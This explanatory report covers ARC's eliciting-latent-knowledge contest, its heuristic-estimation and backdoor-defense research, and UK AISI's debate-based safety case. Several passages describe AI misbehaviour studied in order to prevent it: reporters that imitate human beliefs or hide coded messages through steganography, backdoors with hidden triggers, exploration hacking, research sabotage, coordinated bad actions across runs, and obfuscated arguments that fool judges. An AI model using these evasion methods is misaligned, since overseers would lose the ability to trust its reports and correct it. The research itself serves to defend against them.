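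In several rounds of the report, the builder tries to collect better training data. For example, one person could run the vault and try to fool the others, then label the footage truthfully. If the camera software has a hundred flaws, this operator might exploit flaw 9 while someone watching thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitated the watcher would then answer wrongly in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates an extremely thorough watcher who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter passes every test but still misses an attack that depends on physics no person understands.

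The builder might then use AI assistants to teach people the physics. The breaker replies that explaining something to people may take far more computing than training a network to use it. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might take much less computing to train than one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. This defeats the strategy because ARC wanted a training method that takes only slightly more computing than ordinary training, and a system that does its original job about as well and as fast as before. Someone with unlimited computing could reject this counterexample.

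After these rounds, ARC suspected that better data would never be enough and that a solution would have to take account of what happens inside the network. ARC was still quite hopeful. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50% and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### What the contest paid for

A proposal could win a prize without solving the whole problem. ARC published nine features of the hardest world its researchers had come up with, including a predictor vastly larger than any human model of the same events and some tampering that leaves no trace for later checks to find. A proposal that still worked in that world earned at least $5,000. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC had not considered before and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC offered amounts in between for other contributions,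 such as new counterexamples.

The deadline was 15 February 2022. ARC invited people to email rough outlines for comment and to ask basic questions in public. If several entries had a similar idea, ARC could post a counterexample that later entries also had to address, so the contest got harder as it went on.

This is a generous way to judge answers, but it makes more sense if the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire, as Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. ARC then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu. Karnofsky, who was on ARC's board, told readers they would probably spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. He liked the format because an entrant had to make only one move in the game and could learn from several earlier moves.

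The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first judged the entries that arrived before 14 January. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in awards. ARC counted eight winners, though its list has seven names, with Jacob Hilton appearing in two awards. The largest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but his place on the board made him ineligible.

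The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, according to the final figures in its *ELK prize results*. The full prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody received the $50,000 prize.

### The winning ideas, and how ARC broke them

About half of the prizes went to versions of the idea of rewarding the reporter for being useful to another AI system. For example, a second system might have to reconstruct the predictor's internal state using the reporter's answers. Knowing that the thief has the diamond would help it do this, whereas a human simulator's answers would add little to what the footage already shows.

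The simple way to break this is steganography, hiding messages in innocent text. A reporter could answer "It's there" or "It is there" depending on some unrelated fact useful to the second system, and still be wrong about the diamond. ARC thought a reporter could always do this, so it gave proposals with this weakness only an honourable mention. The winning proposals prevented it, for instance by allowing very few possible answers and requiring all the answers to be consistent with each other.

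To break the improved versions, ARC pointed to questions that the footage cannot answer, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The reporter can give any answer to these without contradicting itself, so its answers can serve as a code. Sensible questions about the vault can have the same problem, because if tampering is possible, the footage does not settle whether it has happened. ARC considered the existence of such questions a substantial extra assumption about the world, which is why the proposals won prizes.

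Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous, meaning that its answers should not change much when the world changes only a little. For example, a thief might repeat the same robbery, putting up a fake screen twice as fast each time. On the ninth attempt the camera just catches the screen going up, and on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives almost the same answers about both attempts, but the human simulator reports a theft on the ninth and a safe diamond on the tenth. Penalising the reporter for sudden jumps in its answers should therefore favour the direct translator.

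It is hard to measure whether the world has changed only a little. The change in the predictor's internal state is an obvious measure, but the predictor might store what it knows as sentences, and adding the word "not" to a sentence is a tiny change that reverses its meaning. With a predictor like that, the direct translator's answers would change sharply, and the human simulator's might be steadier.

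Six of the winning entries on ARC's list limited how much of the predictor's state the reporter could use. To report on the diamond, the direct translator needs facts about the diamond, while the human simulator needs the footage. ARC had two replies, depending on the version:

- If the reporter chooses what to read, it may need less to work out what people will believe than to work out what is true. A thief might disable the camera before deciding whether to go ahead. At that point it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet clear whether it is.
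- If the developers fix in advance which parts the reporter can read, they have to know where the predictor will keep each kind of fact. It might store facts in whatever order it happened to notice them.

Others proposed compressing the predictor's state into a short summary that would let a reporter answer questions but not let anyone reconstruct the footage. ARC replied that the shortest summary might be a description of what people would believe, since such a description leaves out everything people would not understand. ARC was less sure of this counterexample, because finding such a summary might take more computing than is feasible. ARC also conceded that the proposal makes a bad reporter's job harder.

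Abram Demski proposed testing the reporter with hypothetical changes. The developers would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that turned the reporter's answer from "the diamond is there" to "the diamond is gone", rerun the rest of the prediction, and check whether the other answers still made sense. ARC described a reporter that watches one spot in the state for coded messages. The smallest change is then to write a message there, such as "suppose the diamond is gone". The reporter answers as a person would under that supposition, so its answers fit together and it passes the test.

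Three of the winning entries proposed training a series of reporters alongside gradually more capable predictors. Telling the truth may be the simplest policy when the predictor is simple, and after that each reporter needs only a small update. ARC noted that many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. But a predictor might develop a new way of making predictions and use it only slightly at first. The direct translator would have to learn to translate the new method all at once, and simulating a person might require a smaller update.

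The honourable mentions included proposals to reward reporters whose answers varied more with the predictor's state. ARC replied that a reporter could use the state merely as a source of randomness for choosing among stories that fit the footage. Other proposals looked for signs that the reporter contained a model of human thinking. They fail if training produces a human simulator so scrambled that nothing else can use it.

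### What ARC learned for its money

The entries overlapped more than ARC had expected. Most explored approaches its researchers had already considered, although several contained arguments or counterexamples that were new to them. The number and quality of the entries also surprised them. ARC admitted that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, so the list of winners is a poor guide to which ideas were best.

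No proposal worked in the worst case. The contest's main product was a set of extra conditions that a world must meet for training to produce a human simulator, and some of these are quite demanding. For example, the objection to Marks's proposal no longer applies if the predictor's state changes smoothly as the world changes. Someone designing a real training method could find these conditions useful, because they could check whether they hold. But ARC argued for each counterexample informally, so there is no theorem for others to build on.

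The rules also made overlap likely, because ARC was willing to pay for good ideas it already knew and gave all the entrants the same report to start from. This makes sense for recruitment, since sixteen entrants who submit the same good idea have all shown that they understood the problem, but it is an expensive way to get one idea.

### Testing the problem on real models

Christiano and colleagues' report had described an optimistic view that the basic approach of training on easy questions would also work on hard ones. The contest could not test this, because a strategy was rejected if it could plausibly fail. Later researchers have mostly studied whether existing language models encode the truth and how easily it can be extracted. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, started a project on the problem, described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

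In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced an early method called contrast-consistent search. It trains a probe, a simple formula that turns a network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) into a probability. Researchers normally train probes on examples with known answers, but this method uses none. It takes a statement and its opposite and looks for a pattern in the activations that gives them probabilities adding up to 1. Such patterns turned out to carry information about what is true. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), this work established that language models represent the truth internally even when their outputs are unreliable.

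However, this kind of consistency does not distinguish ARC's two reporters. A person fooled by the photograph would give a high probability to the diamond being there and a low one to its being gone, so the human simulator's probabilities also add up to 1. A probe of this type might find either what is true or what people generally believe, and the two are the same on questions that people can answer.

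*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) more directly tested the hope that training on easy questions would generalize to hard ones. The researchers trained models to answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". They then trained probes only on easy questions in Alice prompts and applied them to hard questions in Bob prompts, where the model's own answers were untruthful. The probes still recovered the right answers to a significant extent, and restricting their training to easy questions made them only slightly worse on hard ones.

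This result is encouraging for the optimists, but the setting was an easy one. The researchers knew all the right answers and had shown the model, through Alice, that they wanted truthful answers. ARC's counterexamples depend on a predictor whose concepts are so unlike ours that translating them is harder than imitating a person, and none of these questions required such concepts.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying it when asked. For example, one model wrote replies that suited a female user but would not admit to knowing the user's gender. A second language model, acting as auditor, then had to guess the secret using techniques that examined either the first model's internals or only its text.

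The best techniques in all the settings used only text and relied on prefilling, in which the researcher writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. ARC had suspected that a solution would require looking inside the network, which was apparently unnecessary for secrets like these. But the secrets were facts that people can easily put into words, and prefilling would be less useful for a fact that the model has no human words for. Samuel Marks, who won the top prize in the contest's first round, was one of the researchers.

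A weakness of both experiments is that the researchers built in the dishonesty themselves, perhaps in a way that is easy to undo. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) avoids this by using Chinese language models that already censor some of their answers. Before testing probes on these models, the paper's researchers checked their method by repeating an earlier experiment on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, in which a probe is used to detect deceptive answers in role-playing scenarios. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of 1,000 ordinary responses, the probe caught 86.7% of the deceptive answers. Its score across all thresholds was 0.963, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, matching the earlier result. However, the experiment measures how well a probe detects a model that is playing a part, which may be easier than detecting one that is really concealing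 something.

The most recent methods change how the model itself learns. *Split Personality Training* trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, instead of training a separate system to interpret its activations, on the reasoning that the persona has direct access to the model's internal state. ARC's reporter has the same advantage because it shares most of its computation with the predictor. In theory, the two also share a weakness, since neither design guarantees reports of what is true rather than what the trainers would accept.

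*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) uses ARC's distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator. During training, the researchers tell the model how careful its evaluator is, on a range from poor to good. At deployment, they ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator, hoping it has learned how answers change as evaluation improves and can extrapolate the pattern.

Some contest entrants had suggested nearly the same strategy, and ARC's results include an objection to it. Suppose the training data comes from evaluators at levels 1 to 10, each labelled with its level, and the developers then ask for level 1,000. The model may have learned to imitate the process that produced the data. That process never produced a level 1,000, so the developers can't predict how the model would respond. The objection is enough to reject the strategy in ARC's game. Whether it holds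 for real models has to be tested by experiment, using tasks where researchers know the truth and the best evaluator in the training data does not.

ARC itself kept looking for a solution that would work in the worst case. The next open problem it described as central to its approach was the mathematical problem of how to formalise the presumption that two quantities are independent.

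## How did the Alignment Research Center restate its problem for mathematicians after the prize?

The eliciting latent knowledge contest was hard for mathematicians because nobody had defined what it means for a model to know something or to report it honestly. From late 2022, ARC's researchers turned to questions about matrices, circuits and averages, most of which they could state exactly. These questions were easier to answer but further from the original worry about a diamond that only seems to be in its vault.

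### From true answers to explanations

If a thief puts a perfect photograph in front of the camera, the footage looks good for a different reason than when the diamond is in place. ARC's reporter would have had to put that difference into words, but ARC's researchers came to think that developers might only need to detect it. Developers would work out what inside the predictor normally produces good footage, then reject any plan in which something else produces it. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes it as a tool for checking whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons".

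The question is then why a network behaves as it does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not need people to understand the explanation. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) says it is unsafe to assume that people could understand the structures that matter for safety. ARC instead wants algorithms to use the explanations for formally defined tasks, such as spotting anomalies or estimating the chance of a rare disaster.

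A proof would be the ideal explanation, but it has to rule out every exception, which is probably hopeless for most facts about a large network. Running the network many times gives good estimates of its average behaviour but doesn't explain it. ARC therefore looked for heuristic arguments, which are reasoned estimates that fall short of proof and that people can revise when they find new structure.

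### Presuming independence

ARC's 2022 paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, is about mathematicians' habit of provisionally treating two events as unrelated, and multiplying their probabilities, when they know of no connection between them.

Twin primes, such as 11 and 13, are a standard example. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but mathematicians can estimate how common they are. Near one million, about 1 number in 13.8 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about 1 value of n in 190. But if n is odd, so is n + 2, which doubles the estimate to about 1 in 95. Divisibility by 3 lowers it to about 1 in 127, because both numbers avoid being multiples of 3 for only one value of n in three, whereas independence would suggest four in nine. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and the larger primes bring it to about 1 in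 145, which agrees well with actual counts.

ARC wanted an algorithm that could take a list of arguments about any mathematical quantity and return the best estimate in light of them. It called this a heuristic estimator. The estimates have to be consistent with one another, which turned out to be difficult to achieve even for simple quantities.

### The matrix-completion prize

If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62, so an estimator that gave 0.3 would contradict the other two correlations. A table of correlations with no such contradictions is called positive semidefinite.

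In 2023 ARC offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two questions about such tables. The first was whether an algorithm can quickly tell if a partly filled table can be completed to a positive semidefinite one. The second was whether an algorithm can quickly find a positive semidefinite table that matches chosen entries of the product of a matrix and its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped). According to *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, both questions were closely related to one of the simplest cases in which ARC had no reasonable heuristic estimator that runs in linear time, meaning in time proportional to the size of the problem.

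This acceptance test was much closer to ordinary mathematics than the contest's. ARC expected a solution to be about as clear and easy to check as a paper at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. A solution could have a small error, but its running time could grow only slowly as that error shrank.

Nobody met the test, and in *Matrix completion prize results* (2023), Paul Christiano closed the contest with three partial prizes of $500. One went to Elad Hazan for solving a related problem, one to Shalev Ben-David for reducing the question to computing a known quantity, and one to Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos for their analysis. The pair had argued, without claiming a proof, that the first question probably contains a standard problem about the eigenvalues of sparse matrices, and they doubted that any algorithm could be as fast at high precision as ARC wanted.

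Three weeks later, *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) offered algorithms for both questions whose running time is polynomial in the precision. If that dependence is linear, cutting the error a thousandfold makes the algorithm a thousand times slower, whereas ARC wanted the running time to grow roughly with the number of digits of precision.

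The contest still helped the Alignment Research Center (ARC) test what it could reasonably demand of heuristic estimators. ARC explained that it had spent 2023 refining its goals for them by finding algorithms, finding evidence that some tasks were hard, and working out which properties its uses of the estimators required.

### Defending against backdoors

In 2024 the Alignment Research Center released *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, which turns the problem of defending against backdoors into a game. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave on one particular input, called the trigger. A model with a backdoor resembles a system that behaves well until it has a chance to do something its developers would not allow.

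An attacker and a defender agree on a class of functions. The attacker receives a function from the class and a randomly chosen trigger, then produces another function from the class that differs from the first on the trigger but agrees with it almost everywhere else. The defender sees the altered function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. If the defender nearly always succeeds, the class is defendable. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it might pick an input whose right answer nobody could determine.

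One defense uses learning. The defender runs the suspect function on many random inputs, which almost certainly do not include the trigger, and trains a clean copy on the results. If the copy and the suspect function disagree about the given input, that input is probably the trigger. Any class of functions that is efficiently learnable is therefore also efficiently defendable.

The conjecture is that some class of functions has an efficient defence but no efficient learning method. This matters because large models are expensive to reproduce, and a defender would like to notice a problem without rebuilding the whole model. Nobody can currently prove the conjecture unconditionally, because learning would be easy if every problem whose answers are easy to check were also easy to solve. Most computer scientists doubt that all such problems are easy to solve, but nobody has ruled it out. Christiano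 and his co-authors used cryptographic assumptions to show that such a class of functions exists, and suggested small decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, as a natural example.

They also found that, under another cryptographic assumption, nobody can efficiently defend the class of all circuits of reasonable size, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that the change is undetectable. A defender of a general model therefore needs some extra information about it, such as how the developers trained it. This fits the plan Winer describes, in which ARC would monitor training and record each piece of structure as it appears.

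### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's search for explanations makes sense only if the explanations exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why. ARC formulated an exact version of this principle in 2023 and published it in 2025.

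It concerns reversible circuits, which are networks of simple gates that never give the same output for two different inputs. A circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a verifier, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which receives a circuit and a string of advice and meets two conditions:

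- For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The case n = 3 shows why P is surprising. Of the 512 possible inputs, 64 end in 000. If the circuit shuffles the inputs at random, each of these has about a 1 in 8 chance of producing an output that ends in 000, so about eight should do so. If the 64 are treated as independent, the chance that none does is (7/8)⁶⁴, or about 1 in 5,000. In general the chance is roughly e^(−2ⁿ), which for n = 10 is below 10⁻⁴⁴⁰.

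Some circuits have the property anyway. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones, and the advice could point to the flipping as the reason. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure that a short message can describe.

ARC reached this wording after discarding simpler ones. It first considered ordinary circuits that always output 1, but many large random circuits ignore their input and always give the same answer, so the property is not surprising. Random reversible circuits, by contrast, are thought to behave like random shuffles. A verifier could also have passed the first version by trying a few inputs and accepting if every output was 1. A typical circuit violates the final property on only about one relevant input in 2ⁿ, so when n = 100, a verifier would need around 10³⁰ trials to find a violation.

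The advice is there because structure may be easy to check but hard to find. Without a limit on its length, the advice could list the result for every input.

The 99% matters because if the verifier had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a claim that ARC and most experts don't believe. A filled grid proves that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution, but there is no known short way to prove that a very large puzzle has none. NP = coNP is the claim that short proofs exist in both cases.

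As the conjecture stands, the verifier may accept some circuits that lack the property P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. On average, about one relevant case should violate P, so there is a roughly 37% chance that none does and the circuit has P. The verifier has to accept the circuits of this type that have P, and it may also accept the others because they look the same.

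### What an answer would mean

A verifier that met the conditions would check heuristic arguments as a proof checker checks proofs. However, ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by pure luck. A realistic success would then be a particular verifier that experts believe works. Even that would not be enough for ARC's purposes, because the conjecture is only about whether good advice exists, and ARC also needs a way to find it for a trained network.

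A refutation would be easier to interpret. The Alignment Research Center said it might in that case lose faith in the idea that neural networks are explainable and change direction. It would first have to check that the refutation did not depend on how the problem happened to be worded.

ARC first proved a version about triangles in random networks of points, and outside researchers Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended it to polygons and to a matrix quantity called the permanent. These cases turned out to be true for uninteresting reasons, so ARC moved to circuits. Many theoretical computer scientists think the circuit conjecture is false. By the time the conjecture was published, ARC had already stopped working on it directly but still regarded it as part of the case for its agenda.

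### Matching random sampling

ARC's later work centres on a more practical goal, which is to estimate from a model's weights how likely it is to cause a disaster, then train it until the estimate is low enough. If a model would cause a disaster once in a billion uses, a million test runs will probably miss it, and a capable system might also recognise the tests.

The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any type of network and any level of precision, there is a "mechanistic" estimator of this kind that on average does at least as well as running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimate does not rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, either in the whole model or in any part of it.

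A single neuron's average output can be estimated without sampling. Suppose the neuron multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve, the sum follows a bell curve with standard deviation 5, and the average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. The next layer is harder to estimate because its inputs are no longer independent or bell-shaped, so the estimator has to keep track of how they vary together.

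In Hilton (2026), *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC reported an estimation method that beats sampling for wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. MLPs are a simple type of neural network. Hilton compares this result to the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate each time training changes the weights, which he expects to be much harder.

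Winer, a researcher at ARC, put the chance that the organisation would help prevent a catastrophe at 1%, according to the Romanian news channel Antena 3's account of a New York Times profile. ARC has eight employees.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC turned the base case into a public contest with the company AIcrowd. Entrants wrote a program that received the weights of a random network and estimated the average output of each neuron in the final layer. The score, where lower was better, was the average squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget the program used, with that share counted as at least one half.

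| Round | Network | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from 28 May | 256 neurons wide, 8 layers | None |
| Phase 1, from 18 June | 256 wide, 32 layers | $50,000 |
| Phase 2, until 17 October | 1,024 wide, 16 layers | $100,000 |

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center allowed any method but said it strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling entirely. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), however, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, so the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to give mechanistic methods a better chance.

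jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveyed the methods that participants had published. On the public leaderboard, plain sampling scored about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. An entry by skye_nygaard, which replaced random inputs with a fixed set of evenly spread directions, was 4.2 times better. Team Puffi's best entry was about seven times better. The team also submitted a mechanistic method, which scored about 2.6 times worse than plain sampling.

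Depth was the main obstacle for mechanistic methods, because the small errors from each layer add up to a large one over 32 layers. The *Technique census* reports that the advantage of one of ARC's methods fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. But Team Puffi's two entries show that the approach can still be useful. The team's mechanistic method had 77% less error at the last layer than the ARC-style method they started from. Their best entry relied mostly on sampling and corrected the result with a mechanistic calculation of the ninth layer, which reduced the error by about 18%.

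The contest also produced mathematical results. For example, kaileh57 proved that, for an idealised infinitely wide network, no fixed set of up to 66,048 directions with non-negative weights could beat the set several teams were using by more than about 0.02%. Other entrants therefore have little to gain from looking for better directions. But this result is about sampling, and the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling. The guidelines reserve $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the method that most improves ARC's understanding.

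These figures come from the public leaderboard, which had at least 147 entries when Phase 1 closed. The two best scores, hundreds or thousands of times better than plain sampling, disappeared in the final rescoring, and nobody had explained them. One participant had already asked on the forum whether another entry had been tailored to the 50 public test networks. The organisers also ran each Phase 1 entry on 50 private networks, and Phase 2 prizes depend on a new set that no entrant has seen. The organisers had not released any held-out results by 18 August, when jamesrahenry finished the survey.

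### A counterexample from an AI model

The matching sampling principle still used the informal word "mechanistic", so ARC looked for a formal substitute. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N after N samples. The sum of these errors over N = 1, 2, 3 and so on grows without limit, but slowly, so an estimator needs only a slight advantage over sampling to keep its own sum finite. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always do this. If so, researchers could search for estimators with this formal property and drop the word "mechanistic".

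Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in December, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that the general conjecture fails. They had found estimators with the advantage in several cases, such as estimating what fraction of possible answers satisfies a random logic puzzle. Just as they were about to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which ARC checked in Lean. Strictly, the counterexample refutes a version that counts only the questions an algorithm asks about the input. The main version, which counts all computing, is very likely false too, but disproving it may need a further assumption.

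Non-mechanistic methods could also satisfy the formal substitute, which was another weakness. Some sampling methods that spread their inputs evenly keep the total finite too, so an estimator could pass the formal test without giving ARC the kind of explanation it wanted.

| Question | First published | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two matrix-completion questions | 2023 | Contest closed without a full solution; Angell's algorithms are slower at high precision than ARC asked |
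| Defence without efficient learning | 2024 | Holds under cryptographic assumptions, but not for all circuits |
| No-coincidence conjecture | 2025 | Open when ARC published it; ARC does not expect a proof from the standard axioms |
| Matching sampling principle | 2025 | Unproved and partly informal; ARC has matching estimators for some random structures |
| Strengthened sampling conjecture | 2026 | Refuted in one form, very likely false in the main one |

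Hilton and colleagues regard the counterexample as only weak evidence against the matching sampling principle. But they called it a strategic mistake to have spent about a person-year on a formal question that AI systems would predictably have a good chance of solving soon. ARC has since put more of its effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

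## How does the UK AI Security Institute turn a safety argument into theory problems?

UK AISI starts from the argument a developer would one day want to make that a particular AI system is safe to use. Its researchers write the argument out, find the claims that nobody can yet support, and restate as many of them as they can as questions for an existing academic field. The Alignment Research Center instead started from a worry about AI systems and looked for mathematics that might address it.

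### From an argument to its gaps

UK AISI explained this process in its May 2025 agenda. Its alignment team picks a proposed way of aligning AI systems and writes a safety case sketch for it, as though it had already worked. The team then breaks the main claim into smaller and smaller claims until each one either has some supporting evidence or clearly has none.

Restating a gap usually makes it more precise but less realistic. For example, a sketch might depend on the claim that people will judge debates correctly. A complexity theorist can't determine whether that is true, but can ask whether any rules of debate would still lead to the right result if the judge answered some unknown 1% of questions wrongly.

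UK AISI expects these theory problems to help because specialists can work on them in parallel, without understanding the whole safety argument. One problem on its list is to find the inputs that would make a model misbehave, which it calls eliciting bad contexts. Researchers who study the insides of networks can work on this narrower problem instead of trying to explain an entire network, while theorists working on debate assume that someone will solve it. If nobody does, the theorists' results may be correct but unusable. UK AISI thought the number of theorists working on alignment could grow about tenfold on existing problems alone.

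The team began with sketches that make a claim about honesty. Many of the ways a misaligned system could do great harm involve deceiving people, and people could ask an honest system whether a plan was dangerous. UK AISI also considers honesty easier to define than most other parts of alignment.

### The four claims in the debate sketch

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own AI research. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, does what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked results in a paper that the company will rely on. The developers have trained the agent through debate, and they must defend four claims to show that it is safe.

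The first is that the systems have learned to play the debate game well. This could fail if training gets stuck, or if a model avoids trying a strategy to keep training from reinforcing it, which is called exploration hacking. For example, a debater might know an excellent reply to its opponent but never use it. Developers could test for this by keeping one debater fixed and training its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of robust evidence on this a major gap.

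The second claim is that the game rewards correct answers. If every claim splits into ten smaller ones, six times over, people would have to judge a million endpoints to check everything, whereas a real debate follows a single path to one of them. Buhl and colleagues hope that one path is enough because strong debaters will anticipate where each path leads, just as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about who is better. The debate must reach the same verdict as the full check, and the full check must be right. The full check could be wrong if the judges share a bias, or if a debater uses a word in different senses in different branches. For instance, "tested" might mean "tested by experts" in one branch and "run once" in another, and a judge who sees only one endpoint would not notice.

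The third claim is that the system keeps behaving this way once the company is using it. Buhl and colleagues propose that the developers keep training it, using debates to score the agent's actions and updating the model at regular intervals.

The fourth claim is that being right most of the time is enough. Suppose a run involves 2,000 actions, at most 0.1% of which are bad, and successful sabotage takes 20 bad actions. The agent could then take at most two bad actions, which is too few even if it chooses the most harmful ones. The argument fails if runs can coordinate, since ten runs could take 20 bad actions between them. The developers reset the datacentre to prevent this.

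Most of the problems in the May agenda help to support one of these claims:

| Claim | What is missing | Theory problems | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The systems learned to play well | Evidence that they are not holding back | Use learning theory to elicit bad contexts | Train models to hold back on purpose; measure how much reward a model passes up |
| The game rewards correctness | Rules that defeat obfuscated arguments; limits on how far small errors spread; reliable judges | Details of prover-estimator debate; turning unstable arguments into stable ones; accidental and deliberate mistakes; a definition of honesty; protocols that survive systematic human error | Check whether debate works, whether obfuscated arguments arise and whether stability is a problem; compare ways of using human judges |
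| Behaviour holds in deployment | Protection where a single error is too many | Online training for high-stakes uses, named as a general direction | None listed |
| Mostly right is enough | A way to stop a model choosing the most harmful of many acceptable answers | Define "unexploitable search" | Test methods that make a model choose at random |

Unexploitable search addresses the freedom that most tasks leave a model. There may be thousands of correct ways to write a program, and a model could always pick one that leaves an opening for a later attack. Debate about whether the program is correct would not catch this.

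Five of the seven theory problems address the claim that the game rewards correctness, but the other claims are not necessarily better supported. Complexity theorists already had a precise model of debate to work on, while exploration hacking concerns how large networks learn, for which there is much less theory. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence even for their view that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong, and called it mostly a hunch.

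### A false claim in 1,000 steps

Suppose an AI system has written a large change to a company's software, and a second system, reviewing the change, argues that it has a bug. The reviewer points to one function, the author defends it by tracing what it does, and the reviewer challenges one line of the trace. Eventually they disagree only about which version of a library the company uses, which a human judge can look up without understanding the whole program.

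This works if a debater who knows that an argument is wrong can find the error. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with an argument of 1,000 steps. Exactly one step is false, and neither she nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. Bob has to pick a step to challenge, and 99.9% of the time the judge will find that it is true. Alice therefore wins almost every debate, even though both of them know her claim is false, and training on these results would teach a model to argue this way.

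Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had come up in experiments. In one of her examples, a number N is the product of two very large primes. A quick test can show that N is not prime without finding its factors. Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the possible factors up to the square root of N into 1,000 ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. One of them does, but finding it means factoring N, which is so hard that a common form of encryption relies on the difficulty.

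Bob might point out that even if each of the 1,000 steps were independently 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that all of them were true would be only about 37%. This would not help him under the older rules, which require him to name a flaw.

An earlier solution, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by making debaters write out a complete argument that a person could check. In the software example, the author would have to document all the code fully enough to answer any objection in advance. This gives up much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

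### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and argues for it. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. He only says how likely each of her claims is to be true, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

A debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers a question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if her answer matches one drawn at random using Bob's probability.
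2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, taking into account the answers to the earlier ones.
4. A computer draws an answer to each subclaim using Bob's probabilities and works out whether the original claim would hold. If Bob's new numbers differ from his earlier one in the direction that Alice named, she gains on average, and otherwise she loses.
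5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with higher stakes.
6. When the claim is small enough, a human judge decides it, and the rules compare the judge's answer with Bob's probability.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

The 1,000-step argument is divided into ten blocks of 100 steps, each block into ten groups of ten, and each group into single steps. Alice says yes, and Bob, who knows the argument is wrong, gives a probability of 0%. If he then rated each block 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten were true would be about 35%, and Alice would gain by saying that his 0% was too low.

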